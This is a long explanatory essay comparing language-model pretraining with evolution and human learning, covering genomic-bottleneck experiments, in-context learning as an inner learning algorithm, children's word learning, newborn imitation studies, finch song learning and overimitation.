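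Zador concludes that it is a mistake to compare training a network with an animal's learning. An animal's learning is an inner loop inside the much slower outer loop of evolution, and a network that starts from random weights has to do the work of both. He suggested that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name for its training as "supervised learning", six years before Karpathy called pretraining a crappy evolution. Some of the paper is badly out of date, such as the claim that networks can't approach the language and reasoning of a four-year-old, but this argument doesn't depend on that claim.

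Zador also thinks the bottleneck may be useful. When engineers reuse a trained network for a new task, they usually copy most or all of its weights, including details that only mattered for the old task. A genome has no room for such details, so what it passes on may be more general. As evidence, he notes that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so evolution could have given us a larger one. This evidence is rather weak, because a longer genome need not contain more usable information about the brain.

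### A small network that generates a large one

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with artificial networks. A large network did a task, such as recognizing handwritten digits, and a much smaller one played the part of the genome. The small network takes the labels of two neurons in the large network, written as strings of ones and zeros, and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all the large network's weights.

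The researchers trained the two networks in turn:

1. They trained the large network briefly on the task.
2. They trained the small network to reproduce the large network's new weights.
3. They used the small network to generate a fresh set of weights, which matched only approximately, and began again from those.

For the digits, the researchers repeated this 500 times. The large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the small one had 1,973, a 322-fold compression. They then tested large networks that the small ones had just generated and that had no training of their own.

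| Task | Compression | Score before any training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs (ten categories) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A random network scores 10% on both tasks. Shuffling the weights generated for the digit task brought the score back to 10%, so the small network had captured how the weights were arranged, not just their typical sizes.

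The method also worked for reinforcement learning. On the video game BeamRider, performance before training stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. On a harder task, controlling a simulated cheetah, the researchers report excellent performance at only 4.9-fold compression. Ordinary networks often learned to make the cheetah tumble or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running, while the compressed networks made it run conventionally from the first attempt. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, the compressed networks did badly at first but adapted much faster than ordinary trained networks.

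To the researchers' surprise, the compressed networks generally started ahead on their original task but didn't learn any faster. On the photographs, their learning curve matched that of a randomly initialized network that had already been trained to the same score. So an innate head start can come without an innate talent for learning, and this method mostly supplied the head start.

Results on new tasks were mixed. A genome from the digits made it slightly harder to learn to recognize clothing than starting at random. A genome from the photographs helped a lot with house numbers, reducing training from about 20 passes through the data to one. That was as good as copying the full set of weights, though the genome had 92 times fewer numbers. Transferring only the first layer worked better with the genome than with direct copying, reaching 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes instead of 4.8. Transferring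 only the last two layers made learning slower. These results give some support to Zador's idea that compression keeps what is general, but mainly for early visual processing.

These experiments are a long way from biology. The compression was mostly hundreds or thousands of times, not hundreds of thousands. The trained weights also fed back into the genome, as if children inherited what their parents had learned. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they did it for efficiency. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a 2022 study that avoids this shortcut. In it, Stöckl, Lang and Maass used an evolutionary search over the probabilities that different types of neurons connect, and obtained networks with some innate control of movement.

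### Does innate endowment explain why children need so little text?

Children learn to talk from far fewer words than language models do. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) puts the upper bound on a child's exposure at 30 to 40 million words by age three. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) gives about 50 million by age five, when children's grammar is already much like an adult's. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses 100 million for age 13, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites 350 million for college students.

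For comparison, DeepSeek pretrained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words at 1.3 tokens per word.

| Age | Words heard so far | DeepSeek-V4's training text as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | at most 40 million | at least 600,000 |
| 5 | 50 million | 490,000 |
| 13 | 100 million | 250,000 |
| College | 350 million | 70,000 |

These ratios exaggerate the difference in learning ability, because the model also learns programming languages, law and much else that no child knows. It is fairer to test a model trained on only as many words as a child gets. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* finds that models learn much of their grammar from the first 10 million words. But models trained on under 100 million words hardly do better than chance at forming questions. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports on models trained on transcripts of what individual young children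 heard. With more data, these models improved acceptably on grammar, but less well on meaning and knowledge of the world.

Genes must explain part of what remains, since a puppy in the same house hears the same words and never learns to talk. English is too large to fit in the genome and too recent to have evolved there, but a small innate restriction on what a learner considers can save a lot of data. Zador illustrates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. If any curve with five adjustable numbers is allowed, the next term could be anything, including 42, whereas two points determine all the others if only straight lines are allowed.

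But children also get information that a word count leaves out. They see what people are talking about, they can touch it, and adults respond to what they say. A model trained only on text reads "the cup is on the table" without seeing a cup. Some of the gap may therefore come from the data rather than the learner.

Frank's results suggest that a fixed head start can't be the whole explanation either. He fitted a model of vocabulary growth to records of 1,841 children. In this model, the odds that a child says a given word rise with age to the power κ. If every hour of speech were equally useful, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. Frank's estimates of κ are between 10.6 and 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by at least 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may learn "ibex" from one trip to the zoo.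 When Frank trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the equivalent figure stayed around 1.

An innate store of knowledge would raise a child's starting point, but it wouldn't by itself make each new word easier to learn than the last. Frank suggests that words could get easier because children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and because children use the language they already have to work out new words. The improvement in memory and speed is partly maturation, and so partly due to genes. His data come from parents' reports and can't separate these causes. Nobody can yet say what fraction of the gap is innate, and there may be no single fraction, since an innate restriction helps more when the learner's data suit it.

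### Sutskever's argument from recent skills

Sutskever thinks evolution can explain some fast human learning but not all of it. He told Patel that evolution has given people "a small amount of the most useful information possible". Our ancestors needed to move and see for hundreds of millions of years, so people may well have inherited a very good prior for both. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever thinks his own eyesight at age five was already good enough to recognize cars for driving.

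Mathematics and programming are different because they didn't exist until recently, so evolution had no time to prepare anyone for them. People nevertheless learn them reliably from little data. Sutskever infers that this ability probably doesn't come from a complicated prior, and that people "might have just better machine learning, period". Patel pointed out that models are already better than the average person at these subjects, but Sutskever's claim is about how well people learn them, not how well they perform afterwards. Sutskever also listed language, but he put more weight on mathematics and programming, which is sensible because language is much older.

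One reply is that new skills can rely on abilities that evolved long ago. Zador quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described abstract thought as a new trick, perhaps less than 100,000 years old, that works only because it is supported by much older knowledge of how to sense and move. Zador adds that there is no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks. On this view, someone learning geometry relies on an old ability to picture space, and a programmer relies on old abilities to plan and keep track of things.

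This is a good objection to the inference that recent skills have no evolved prior behind them, but it weakens Sutskever's conclusion less. Machinery that evolved for finding food and also works for writing software must be very general, and the difference between a prior that general and a better learning method is partly a matter of wording. It is still disputed how much specific content people inherit. If they inherit a lot, they should learn new skills quickly when these resemble old ones and slowly when they don't. People find statistics much harder than throwing a ball, which is some evidence for the objection.

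People who take up programming at 18 also have 18 years of other learning to build on. Sutskever anticipates this objection, saying that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's pretraining data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply and doesn't make the same mistakes. His answer is reasonable if the amount of data is what matters, but weaker if a childhood of seeing, doing and being corrected teaches more per hour than text does.

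The chick experiments complicate the other half of his argument. He gives evolution the most credit for vision, but transformers that started with random weights learned to group objects by shape from a simulated chick's view of a single object. We therefore can't tell whether a learner inherited a rich prior just from whether the skill it learns quickly is old or new. If people's advantage is mostly a compact learning method, engineers might discover it without rerunning evolution or copying its results. If it is mostly inherited content, they need another source for that content, and human text can supply only the parts that people have written down.

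## Does pretraining on text give a network the same kind of thing?

Patel objected that evolution provides a way of finding knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining also builds circuits for learning, because internet text is full of patterns to complete. He would like to keep these circuits and remove many of the facts, leaving what he calls the "cognitive core". He told Patel that agents built on language models do badly on tasks far from anything on the internet, and that they might do better if they remembered less. His reply holds only if the circuits really learn, and building the core would also require a way to separate them from the facts.

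### A learning algorithm inside the network

Given a few invented words with their invented plurals, a language model can often form the plural of another invented word. This in-context learning leaves the weights fixed, so it must happen in the arithmetic that the network does on its input. Gradient descent on the weights is then an outer loop, and the network it produces runs an inner loop, which nobody programs, whenever it processes text.

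Karpathy's example was linear regression, which means fitting a line to points. Researchers give a transformer some pairs of numbers *x* and *y* that lie on a line, then a new *x*, and train it to predict the matching *y*. They use a different line each time, so the network can't succeed by memorizing one.

Suppose the pairs are (1, 3) and (2, 6) and the new *x* is 4, so the right answer is 12. An ordinary gradient-descent program starts with a slope of zero. It multiplies each error by its *x*, adds up the results, and changes the slope by a small fraction of the total. The errors are 3 and 6, so the total is 3 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 15. If the fraction is 0.1, the slope becomes 1.5 and the prediction becomes 6. Two more steps bring the prediction to 9 and then 10.5, each halving the remaining error.

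Attention, the operation a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens, can make the same prediction without computing a slope. It compares the new *x* with each earlier *x* and uses the results as weights on the earlier *y* values. If it compares them by multiplying, the weights are 4 × 1 = 4 and 4 × 2 = 8. The weighted sum is 4 × 3 + 8 × 6 = 60, and a tenth of that is 6, which is the prediction after one step of gradient descent.

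Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that one layer of slightly simplified attention can do this for problems with any number of inputs. They also found that training reaches nearly the same solution. A trained layer made almost the same predictions as one gradient step, even on inputs larger than any it had trained on. After a correction for scale, averaging its weights with the researchers' hand-built ones didn't raise the loss. When *x* and *y* were given as separate tokens, as in ordinary text, a two-layer network learned to copy each pair together in its first layer and take the gradient step in its second.

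Networks with more layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient descent steps. They matched a variant that also corrects for curvature, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers instead learn a second-order method, which uses curvature directly. In the example above, such a method would divide the 15 by 1² + 2² = 5 and reach the correct slope of 3 in one step. The two accounts overlap, since von Oswald's deeper networks also corrected for curvature.

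Transformers can also implement the inner loop in more than one way. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a transformer can compute a gradient step with a fixed number of layers, however many inputs the problem has. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) covers transformers that write out successive estimates of the line itself, which lets them take many gradient steps instead of one.

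These results show that an outer loop can produce a recognizable learning algorithm that nobody wrote, but not that ChatGPT uses this one. The networks were small and trained only on regression, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain a limited part of what large models do. Karpathy thought language models might run some "funky gradient descent" internally, but added that nobody really knows.

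### Why would predicting text produce it?

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave a good reason to doubt that pretraining would produce a strong inner learner. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he imagines training a network to read a biology textbook and answer quiz questions. The network can succeed by learning from the book or by using biology already stored in its weights. The more biology its weights store, the less it gains from being able to learn. Evolution avoided this problem because a genome is too small to store the textbook's contents.

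Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that the right training data can supply the missing incentive to learn from examples in context. They trained transformers on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence contained eight labeled characters, followed by one for the network to label. In the main experiments, a character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels and ignore the examples. To test the network, the researchers randomly labeled two characters it had never seen 0 and 1, and gave it four examples of each.

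The networks learned from those examples only if their training data was bursty and varied. In bursty data, a character that appears once in a sequence tends to appear again soon. Varied data has many different characters, each rare. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning. Letting a character's label differ from one sequence to the next also helped.

Text has all these properties. The surname of a minor character may appear thirty times in one novel and in no other book, and the meaning of "bank" depends on whether an article is about rivers or loans. Weights can't store who did what in a book the network has never processed. Some of what the network must predict is always new, so it keeps gaining from the ability to learn on the spot.

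Byrnes's worry was still partly right. In Chan's experiments, networks that learned well from context were worse at remembering labels from training, and some gradually lost their in-context learning as they came to rely on what their weights had stored. Networks kept both abilities when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions of words in natural languages. Recurrent networks, an older design, didn't learn from context on the same data, so architecture mattered too. None of this data was text, so the benefit here came from its statistics rather than from human authorship, which gives some hope to people who want to pretrain on artificial data.

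A network that adapts to its input might only be recognizing a task it has seen before. Raventós, Paul and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) by pretraining transformers on a fixed list of regression problems, each with eight inputs and some random noise. When the list was short, the network behaved as if it compared the examples with every problem on the list and averaged the ones that fitted best. It did very well on problems from the list and badly on new ones.

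This changed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 problems. Beyond that point, the network behaved much like ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works on any such problem, including ones not on the list. When the list was shorter than this threshold, training on more data from it made the network rely more on the problems it knew. When the list was longer, more data from the same list made the network better at new problems but slightly less accurate on its training problems.

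Deeper or wider networks needed a longer list before they switched, and penalizing large weights made them switch sooner. Networks with less room to memorize therefore became general learners more easily. This fits Zador's idea that a small genome may be useful to animals, and it suggests that very large models need very varied data to learn methods and not just answers.

### How well does it learn?

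In one respect, in-context learning is better than the training that produced it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on facts about fictional celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, 2025). When they fine-tuned the model on these facts, it almost never picked out the right name from the description, but it was nearly always right when they put the same facts in its input.

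In-context learning had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning when the words were invented, and almost none on the hardest test, where the model was given only the larger category a thing belonged to and had to infer everything else. The researchers also had a model generate inferences from the facts in its input, then fine-tuned on those inferences as well. Fine-tuning then often matched or outperformed in-context learning. Inferences made in context can therefore be trained into the weights, though in this experiment people had to arrange it.

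Other tests look at how a model uses the examples in its prompt. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) followed a family of models through training and concluded that in-context learning is more than recalling the training text but less than an independent symbolic algorithm. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built prompts in which the nearest example suggested one answer and the rule behind all the examples suggested another. About a third of the 17 models preferred to copy the nearest example, and most of the rest followed the rule. A model that scores well from a few examples may therefore be using a shallow method such as copying, though often it is not.

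Models can also learn something from their input without being able to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned ordinary words to the squares of a grid. They didn't show models the grid, only the sequence of words along a walk from square to square. After enough steps, the models' internal activity reflected the layout, with neighbouring words represented similarly. The researchers then gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, and asked the models to apply it to another word. On a 4-by-4 grid, open-weight models were right only about 40% of the time. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt simply listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main difficulty.

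Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better when the words lay along a line. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest models Lepori and colleagues tested, still failed on grids. Both date from 2025, so we can infer little from this about the best current models. The failures do show that a learner needs to be able to use a representation as well as have it, and pretraining had not reliably taught this.

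*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the way people learn on the job. Experts wrote 500 documents containing knowledge that models were very unlikely to have seen in pretraining, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a new product, and the models had to apply it. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models tested, solved 23.7% of the 1,899 tasks. Without the documents, a model solved under 1%, so nearly all of its success came from what it had just learned.

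The low score is partly due to strict marking, since an answer must meet every requirement and a typical task has about 17. A model that met each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only 42% of such tasks. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements. When it missed just one, the problem was usually a local rule about how to answer rather than a missing fact. For example, a model might identify a skipped event number in a log but not write the exact warning that the manual requires.

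Zhong and colleagues then had the model list the document's rules before answering, check its draft against the list and fix any mistakes. This raised its score from 22.6% to 28.1%. The lists covered 94% of the rules that graders were looking for, so the model had less trouble finding the rules than remembering to follow them. Good employees make lists too, so needing one doesn't show that the model can't learn, but people usually notice the need without being told.

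### Hazy memory and working memory

Patel suggested that in-context learning may seem more intelligent than pretraining because the model stores far more about each token in its context than about each training token. In his example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 holds 1.12 trillion bits at 16 bits per weight and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 0.07 bits per training token.

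While the model is running, it stores a record of each input token in the KV cache so that later tokens can attend to it. Each of this model's 80 layers stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per token, at two bytes per number, for a total of 320 kilobytes per token. That is about 35 million times as much as 0.07 bits.

Karpathy broadly agreed. He compared the knowledge in a model's weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the text in its input to working memory. A model asked about a book from memory will give a roughly correct account, but it does much better if someone pastes in the chapter.

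The comparison is useful, but the 35 million is a misleading measure of how much the model learns. Llama 3 chooses each token from a list of 128,256, so a token carries at most 17 bits of information. The other 2.6 million or so bits in the cache come from calculations the network has done on that token, using its weights and the earlier tokens. Measured by information received, the gap is at most 17 divided by 0.07, or a factor of about 230. It is smaller in practice because text is partly predictable. The weights also don't need to store a fact again each time it is repeated, and an important fact may occur thousands of times.

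Fast access probably explains more than the amount stored does. The cache stores each fact separately, where the next calculation can use it, while the weights store millions of facts in the same numbers. This would help explain why the model in Lampinen's experiment could reverse a statement in its input but not one in its weights.

At 140 gigabytes, the weights are still about 180 times the size of the human genome, and the genome also has to encode how to build a body. Patel's objection is therefore right about the proportions. Pretraining produces a learner, as Karpathy says, but it also passes on far more content than a genome could hold.

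### Can anyone remove the facts?

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the interpretability company Goodfire came close to testing the cognitive core. They split a model's weights into components and ranked them by the curvature of the loss as each one changes. This ranking separates components used across many kinds of text from those used to recite particular passages. They then suppressed the components used for recitation.

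The edited models recited much less training text and got worse at recalling facts. They could still reason logically and answer questions about facts supplied in the prompt. This is roughly what Karpathy would hope for. But they also got worse at arithmetic, which suggests that they had been doing sums partly with specialized mechanisms that resemble memorized facts more than general reasoning.

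A core also needs some facts. To apply the laws of an invented country, a model has to know what a contract is and why a court might follow an earlier decision. This kind of knowledge makes new information easier to learn, even if knowing the birthdays of minor film actors doesn't. Merullo's experiment doesn't show how much a model can forget before it stops understanding what it is told.

### What plays the part of evolution?

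Whether pretraining is like evolution also depends on which features of evolution are being compared. Karpathy cares that something prepares the learner before rewards arrive. Byrnes and Quintin Pope, who both wrote before Karpathy's essay, were mainly interested in what we can learn from evolution about future AI, and they drew the comparison differently.

| What corresponds to evolution | What corresponds to an animal's learning | What one may infer |
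|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (Karpathy) | Reinforcement learning and in-context learning | Training on trillions of tokens partly replaces evolutionary history, so a child's word count is the wrong yardstick |
| Engineers designing the architecture and learning algorithm (Byrnes) | All training, including pretraining | A child is a fair yardstick, and engineers should look for a better learning algorithm |
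| Nothing in current practice (Pope) | All training, including pretraining | The history of human evolution is no guide to how suddenly AI will improve |

Byrnes compares the genome to the code that engineers write to build and train a network. Both are small, and neither contains much knowledge of the world. In this analogy, running the training code is like growing up, and the trained network is like an adult. Engineers take the place of evolution, designing the code deliberately.

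He expects this to continue because automated search suits some problems better than others. It is good at finding algorithms that take little compute to run and are horribly complicated, such as one that recognizes trucks. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run but rest on fairly simple principles, so people can invent them and have invented all the famous ones. The regression experiments are a small exception because training found a learning algorithm, but it was close to a method that engineers already had and could write in a few lines.

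Byrnes considered the possibility that training would produce a network with both a large store of knowledge and its own way of adding to it. He thought the evolution analogy was most likely to hold in this case, and he called his objections here probably the weakest part of his argument against the analogy. Besides the textbook problem, he objected that developers would have to solve the same problem twice. Gradient descent would need to build understanding in the weights, and the network would then need a different method to build it while the weights stayed fixed.

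Language models can learn the rules of an invented legal system from a document, but they don't use what they learn as reliably as one would like, and they lose it once the document is no longer in their input. Byrnes predicted that if models like GPT-3 led to artificial general intelligence, it would be because developers kept updating the weights during use. People learn this way, with no separate training stage, and Javed wants to build systems that do too.

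In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope rejects the comparison for a different reason. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly leap, as human abilities did, and the methods for keeping it safe stop working. Pope argues that the human leap had a cause that AI development doesn't share. A brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. For most animals, nearly all of that learning dies with them, and only a slight change in the species' genes remains.

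Culture let people keep some of what each generation learned. Pope estimates that if even one part in 10,000 of that learning reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Developers don't throw away a network's learning after each small improvement to its design, so he sees no similar gain available to AI from starting to keep what it learns. He still thinks AI could improve very quickly, for example by doing AI research, but the evidence for that has to come from AI.

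In-context learning fits Pope's picture of evolution better than one might expect. During pretraining, the inner learner starts afresh with each passage and loses what it has learned at the end, and then the weights change slightly. But even a passage of a million tokens would give it less than a thousandth of Pope's 1.2 billion updates. The outer loop also calculates how each weight affected each prediction, while natural selection depends only on which animals had more young. So the resemblance gives no reason to expect the sudden leap that Pope argues against.

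Pope's account also suggests that pretraining resembles an education more than an evolutionary history. Text is much of what culture passes on, and children receive it after birth, on top of whatever their genes supply. This comparison seems right for the facts in a base model, but it leaves out the circuits for learning, since a child can already learn before the first lesson.

Karpathy's comparison is good enough for his main purpose, because pretraining can get a learner past the cold start as well as an instinct can, even if it is more like an education. The comparison is less useful for judging how efficiently networks learn. If training has to replace both evolution and childhood, as Zador argued, then the ratio of a model's trillions of words to a child's 50 million doesn't measure how much better the child's learning algorithm is.

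## Do people and animals learn by imitation?

Children can learn before anyone teaches them, but much of what they later learn comes from other people. When Patel said that children begin by imitating, Sutton replied "of course not", and later said that there is "no basic animal learning process called imitation". Karpathy defends pretraining but mostly agrees with Sutton about this. A reader's comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* suggests that Sutton's denial makes sense only in the strict terms of reinforcement learning. That is roughly right, because Sutton and Patel used "imitation" to mean different things.

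### Three meanings of one word

Suppose a child is learning to say "Paris". Her "imitation" could mean any of these:

1. Receiving the correct motor output. Someone supplies the actual commands that she should send to her lips, tongue and vocal cords.
2. Copying an observed result. She hears the word and tries things until she makes the same sound.
3. Copying an observed method. She watches how her mother's lips move and moves her own in the same way.

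In imitation learning, which includes pretraining, the learner is given the correct output. Sutton told Sequoia Capital's interviewers that no animal learns like this, because nobody gives us examples of how our muscles should twitch. Even at school, a pupil who is taught that the capital of France is Paris hears only the teacher's voice, and has to work out for herself which muscle movements produce the words. Javed added that the teacher's movements wouldn't work for her anyway, because her mouth has a different shape and the same movements would make a different sound.

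Karpathy likewise says that animals watch demonstrations but never "teleoperate" one another. The nearest case he can think of is an adult guiding a child's hand with a spoon, and even then he isn't sure that the child's brain trains on the movement.

Patel's examples were children who shape their mouths like their mothers' and, when older, copy how their band hunts deer. These are cases of copying a result or a method. Psychologists usually use "imitation" to mean copying a method, which *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* describes as copying the form of a behaviour. Seeing someone else's lips doesn't tell a learner which of her own muscles to use, a difficulty psychologists call the correspondence problem. Sutton came close to the distinction between result and method when he told Patel that infants may want to make the same sounds as adults but have no targets for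 their actions. Children could therefore depend on copying, as Patel says, even if Sutton is right that nobody gives them the correct output.

### Can newborns copy a face?

If babies could copy faces from birth, evolution would have given them a solution to the correspondence problem. *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates* (Meltzoff and Moore, 1977) reported that they can. In the first of two experiments, an adult showed six infants, aged 12 to 17 days, four gestures: pushing out the lips, opening the mouth, sticking out the tongue and moving the fingers in sequence. Students watched videos of the infants without knowing which gesture each had just seen, and ranked the gestures by how likely the infant was to be copying them. They favoured the right one more often than chance would explain.

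The adult sometimes had to repeat a gesture until the infant paid attention, so he might have unwittingly continued until the infant happened to match him. To rule this out, Meltzoff and Moore gave 12 more infants a pacifier to suck while they watched. The adult then put on a blank expression, removed the pacifier and waited for 150 seconds. Infants stuck out their tongues more after seeing a tongue than an open mouth, and opened their mouths more after seeing an open mouth. The infants couldn't see their own faces, so Meltzoff and Moore concluded that people are born able to match what they see with what they feel their bodies doing.

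Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (2016). They recruited 106 infants and showed them 11 things for a minute each, at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. Nine were gestures or sounds that an infant might copy, and the other two were a spoon poking through a tube and a box opening. After excluding sessions in which infants slept or cried, they analyzed 64 infants across all four ages. The researchers could compare how often infants made each gesture after seeing it and after seeing each of the other ten things.

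Infants were tested on nine gestures at four ages, giving 36 comparisons. In 14 of these, they made the matching gesture significantly more often than they did for at least one of the ten alternatives, but in none did they make it significantly more often than for all ten. At one week and nine weeks, infants stuck out their tongues more often when they saw a tongue sticking out than when they saw an open mouth, as Meltzoff and Moore had found. But the difference wasn't significant when the alternative was a happy face. A lively face may excite babies, and excited babies may stick out their tongues, though Oostenbroek and colleagues point out that this wouldn't explain why faces making sounds had less effect.

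Researchers continued to dispute whether newborns imitate. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019), in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, reported that 42 newborns no more than three days old copied tongue, head and finger movements. Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, in *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, then combined 336 results from 26 papers and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is fairly large. None of 13 differences in method explained why results varied so much, but the researchers' institution did. Six of 16 research groups consistently found imitation. Less precise studies also tended to report larger effects, as would happen if small studies that found nothing went unpublished.

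Davis and colleagues allow that the successful groups may do something important that nobody has recorded. The large study and the signs of publication bias make it more likely that newborns don't imitate, or do so too weakly to matter much. Oostenbroek and colleagues suggest that imitation may begin at around six to eight months, which fits Sutton's question to Patel about what children are supposed to be imitating in their first six months.

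If imitation isn't innate, children must learn it, perhaps by seeing and feeling their own movements at the same time. *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation* (Richmond, Parrett and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving four-month-olds daily time in front of a mirror. After two weeks, watching a face activated the movement areas of their brains more strongly, but they didn't copy faces any more than before. It is therefore still unclear how children solve the correspondence problem.

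### How a young finch learns its father's song

Songbirds show how an animal can copy a result without receiving the correct output. A young male zebra finch memorizes an adult's song, usually his father's, by about 35 days of age. He then babbles and practises until his song settles at around 90 days. White-crowned sparrows memorize songs in spring but don't start singing until autumn. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* explains that isolating a young sparrow during that gap does no harm, but deafening it during that gap prevents normal song. So once the bird has memorized the song, it no longer needs the tutor but must still hear itself.

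Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, looked for the signal that guides this practice. They raised six young males with their parents until about day 47, then isolated them and recorded 25 song syllables as they developed. They also measured dopamine in a part of the brain that controls singing. In experiments with food rewards, dopamine rises when a reward is better than expected and falls when it is worse. In the young birds, it rose when a bird sang a syllable closer to his eventual adult version than the average of his last 11 attempts, and fell when he sang it further from that version. His later singing tended to move towards the versions that had come with more dopamine.

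Kasdin's recordings show a correlation, but another group blocked the signal. Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) describes finches that practised alone in soundproof rooms. Researchers gave them drugs that blocked either dopamine or another chemical messenger, acetylcholine, in the same part of the brain. The birds still sang a lot but made little progress. No one rewarded the birds, so the reward must have come from their own brains.

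This looks like reinforcement learning in which the tutor provides the standard for the reward but not the actions. *Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte et al., 2025) presents a model of how this might work. Its simulated brain circuit learns to predict the tutor's song and cancel it out, so most of the circuit's cells stay quiet when the song is right and respond when it is wrong. The researchers then used this error signal to train a simple reinforcement learning program, which learned to reproduce the songs of real birds. One version of the circuit also matched recordings from the brains of adult finches fairly well, although that doesn't prove young birds learn this way.

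Leitão and Gahr (2024), in *Babbling opens the sensory phase for imitative vocal learning*, found that babbling prompts a bird to start memorizing song, so even the listening stage depends on the bird's own activity. This supports Sutton's view of learning as an active process. But a bird that practices without a tutor doesn't develop a normal song. Learning to sing requires both trial and error and other animals' knowledge, and neither seems like a small addition to the other.

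### Needless steps and seal hunting

Children also copy methods, sometimes including steps that are useless. In a well-known 2005 experiment, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box with a stick. Some of the steps they demonstrated had no effect. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied the useless steps too. When it was transparent and they could see that these steps did nothing, they mostly skipped them. Three- and four-year-old children copied the useless steps in both cases, which psychologists call overimitation. Davis and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that great apes typically reproduce the outcome of an action, while children faithfully copy the action itself.

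The chimpanzees' approach was more intelligent for that box, but a learner often can't tell which steps are useless. Patel told Sutton about the work of Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how culture evolves. In Patel's summary, an Arctic hunter has to know how to make the bait, find the seal, and process the food so that it won't poison anyone. Nobody could work all this out alone, so people have to copy their elders, perhaps with small changes, and the useful changes accumulate over many generations.

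Copying helps so much because it leaves far fewer possibilities to test. As an invented example, suppose that a hunt has ten steps, each with five plausible versions, and succeeds only if all ten are right. Trying one of the 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations each day could take 27,000 years. A hunter who copies everything but gets one step wrong has at most 40 single changes to try, so copying gets the hunter past the cold start problem. Copying useless steps can also be sensible, because a wasted step takes only a little effort, while leaving out a step that removes poison may kill someone.

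Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called such copying "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital's interviewers that learning from others is "extremely important", but still insisted that it isn't supervised learning. One interviewer, Alfred Lin, argued that the human brain has hardly evolved in 10,000 years, and Sutton agreed that it is "fundamentally the same machine". If so, most of what people can do now and couldn't do then must come from accumulated knowledge. But people already had the ability to learn and use that knowledge, and Sutton wants to explain that ability. Patel cares more about what people copied, because he wants to explain how they got to the moon.

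### What this implies for pretraining

People can therefore rely heavily on what others know without learning the way a language model does in pretraining. A child or a finch sees or hears what another did, tries to copy it, and learns from the result how well the attempt went. A network in pretraining gets no information about how its own attempt would have turned out.

Karpathy suggests that a closer equivalent to human learning would be to give the model a maths problem with a person's worked solution, and reward it if its own answer is correct. The model could then learn from the solution without having to reproduce it word for word. But a model needs in-context learning to use a worked solution, and that ability currently comes from pretraining.

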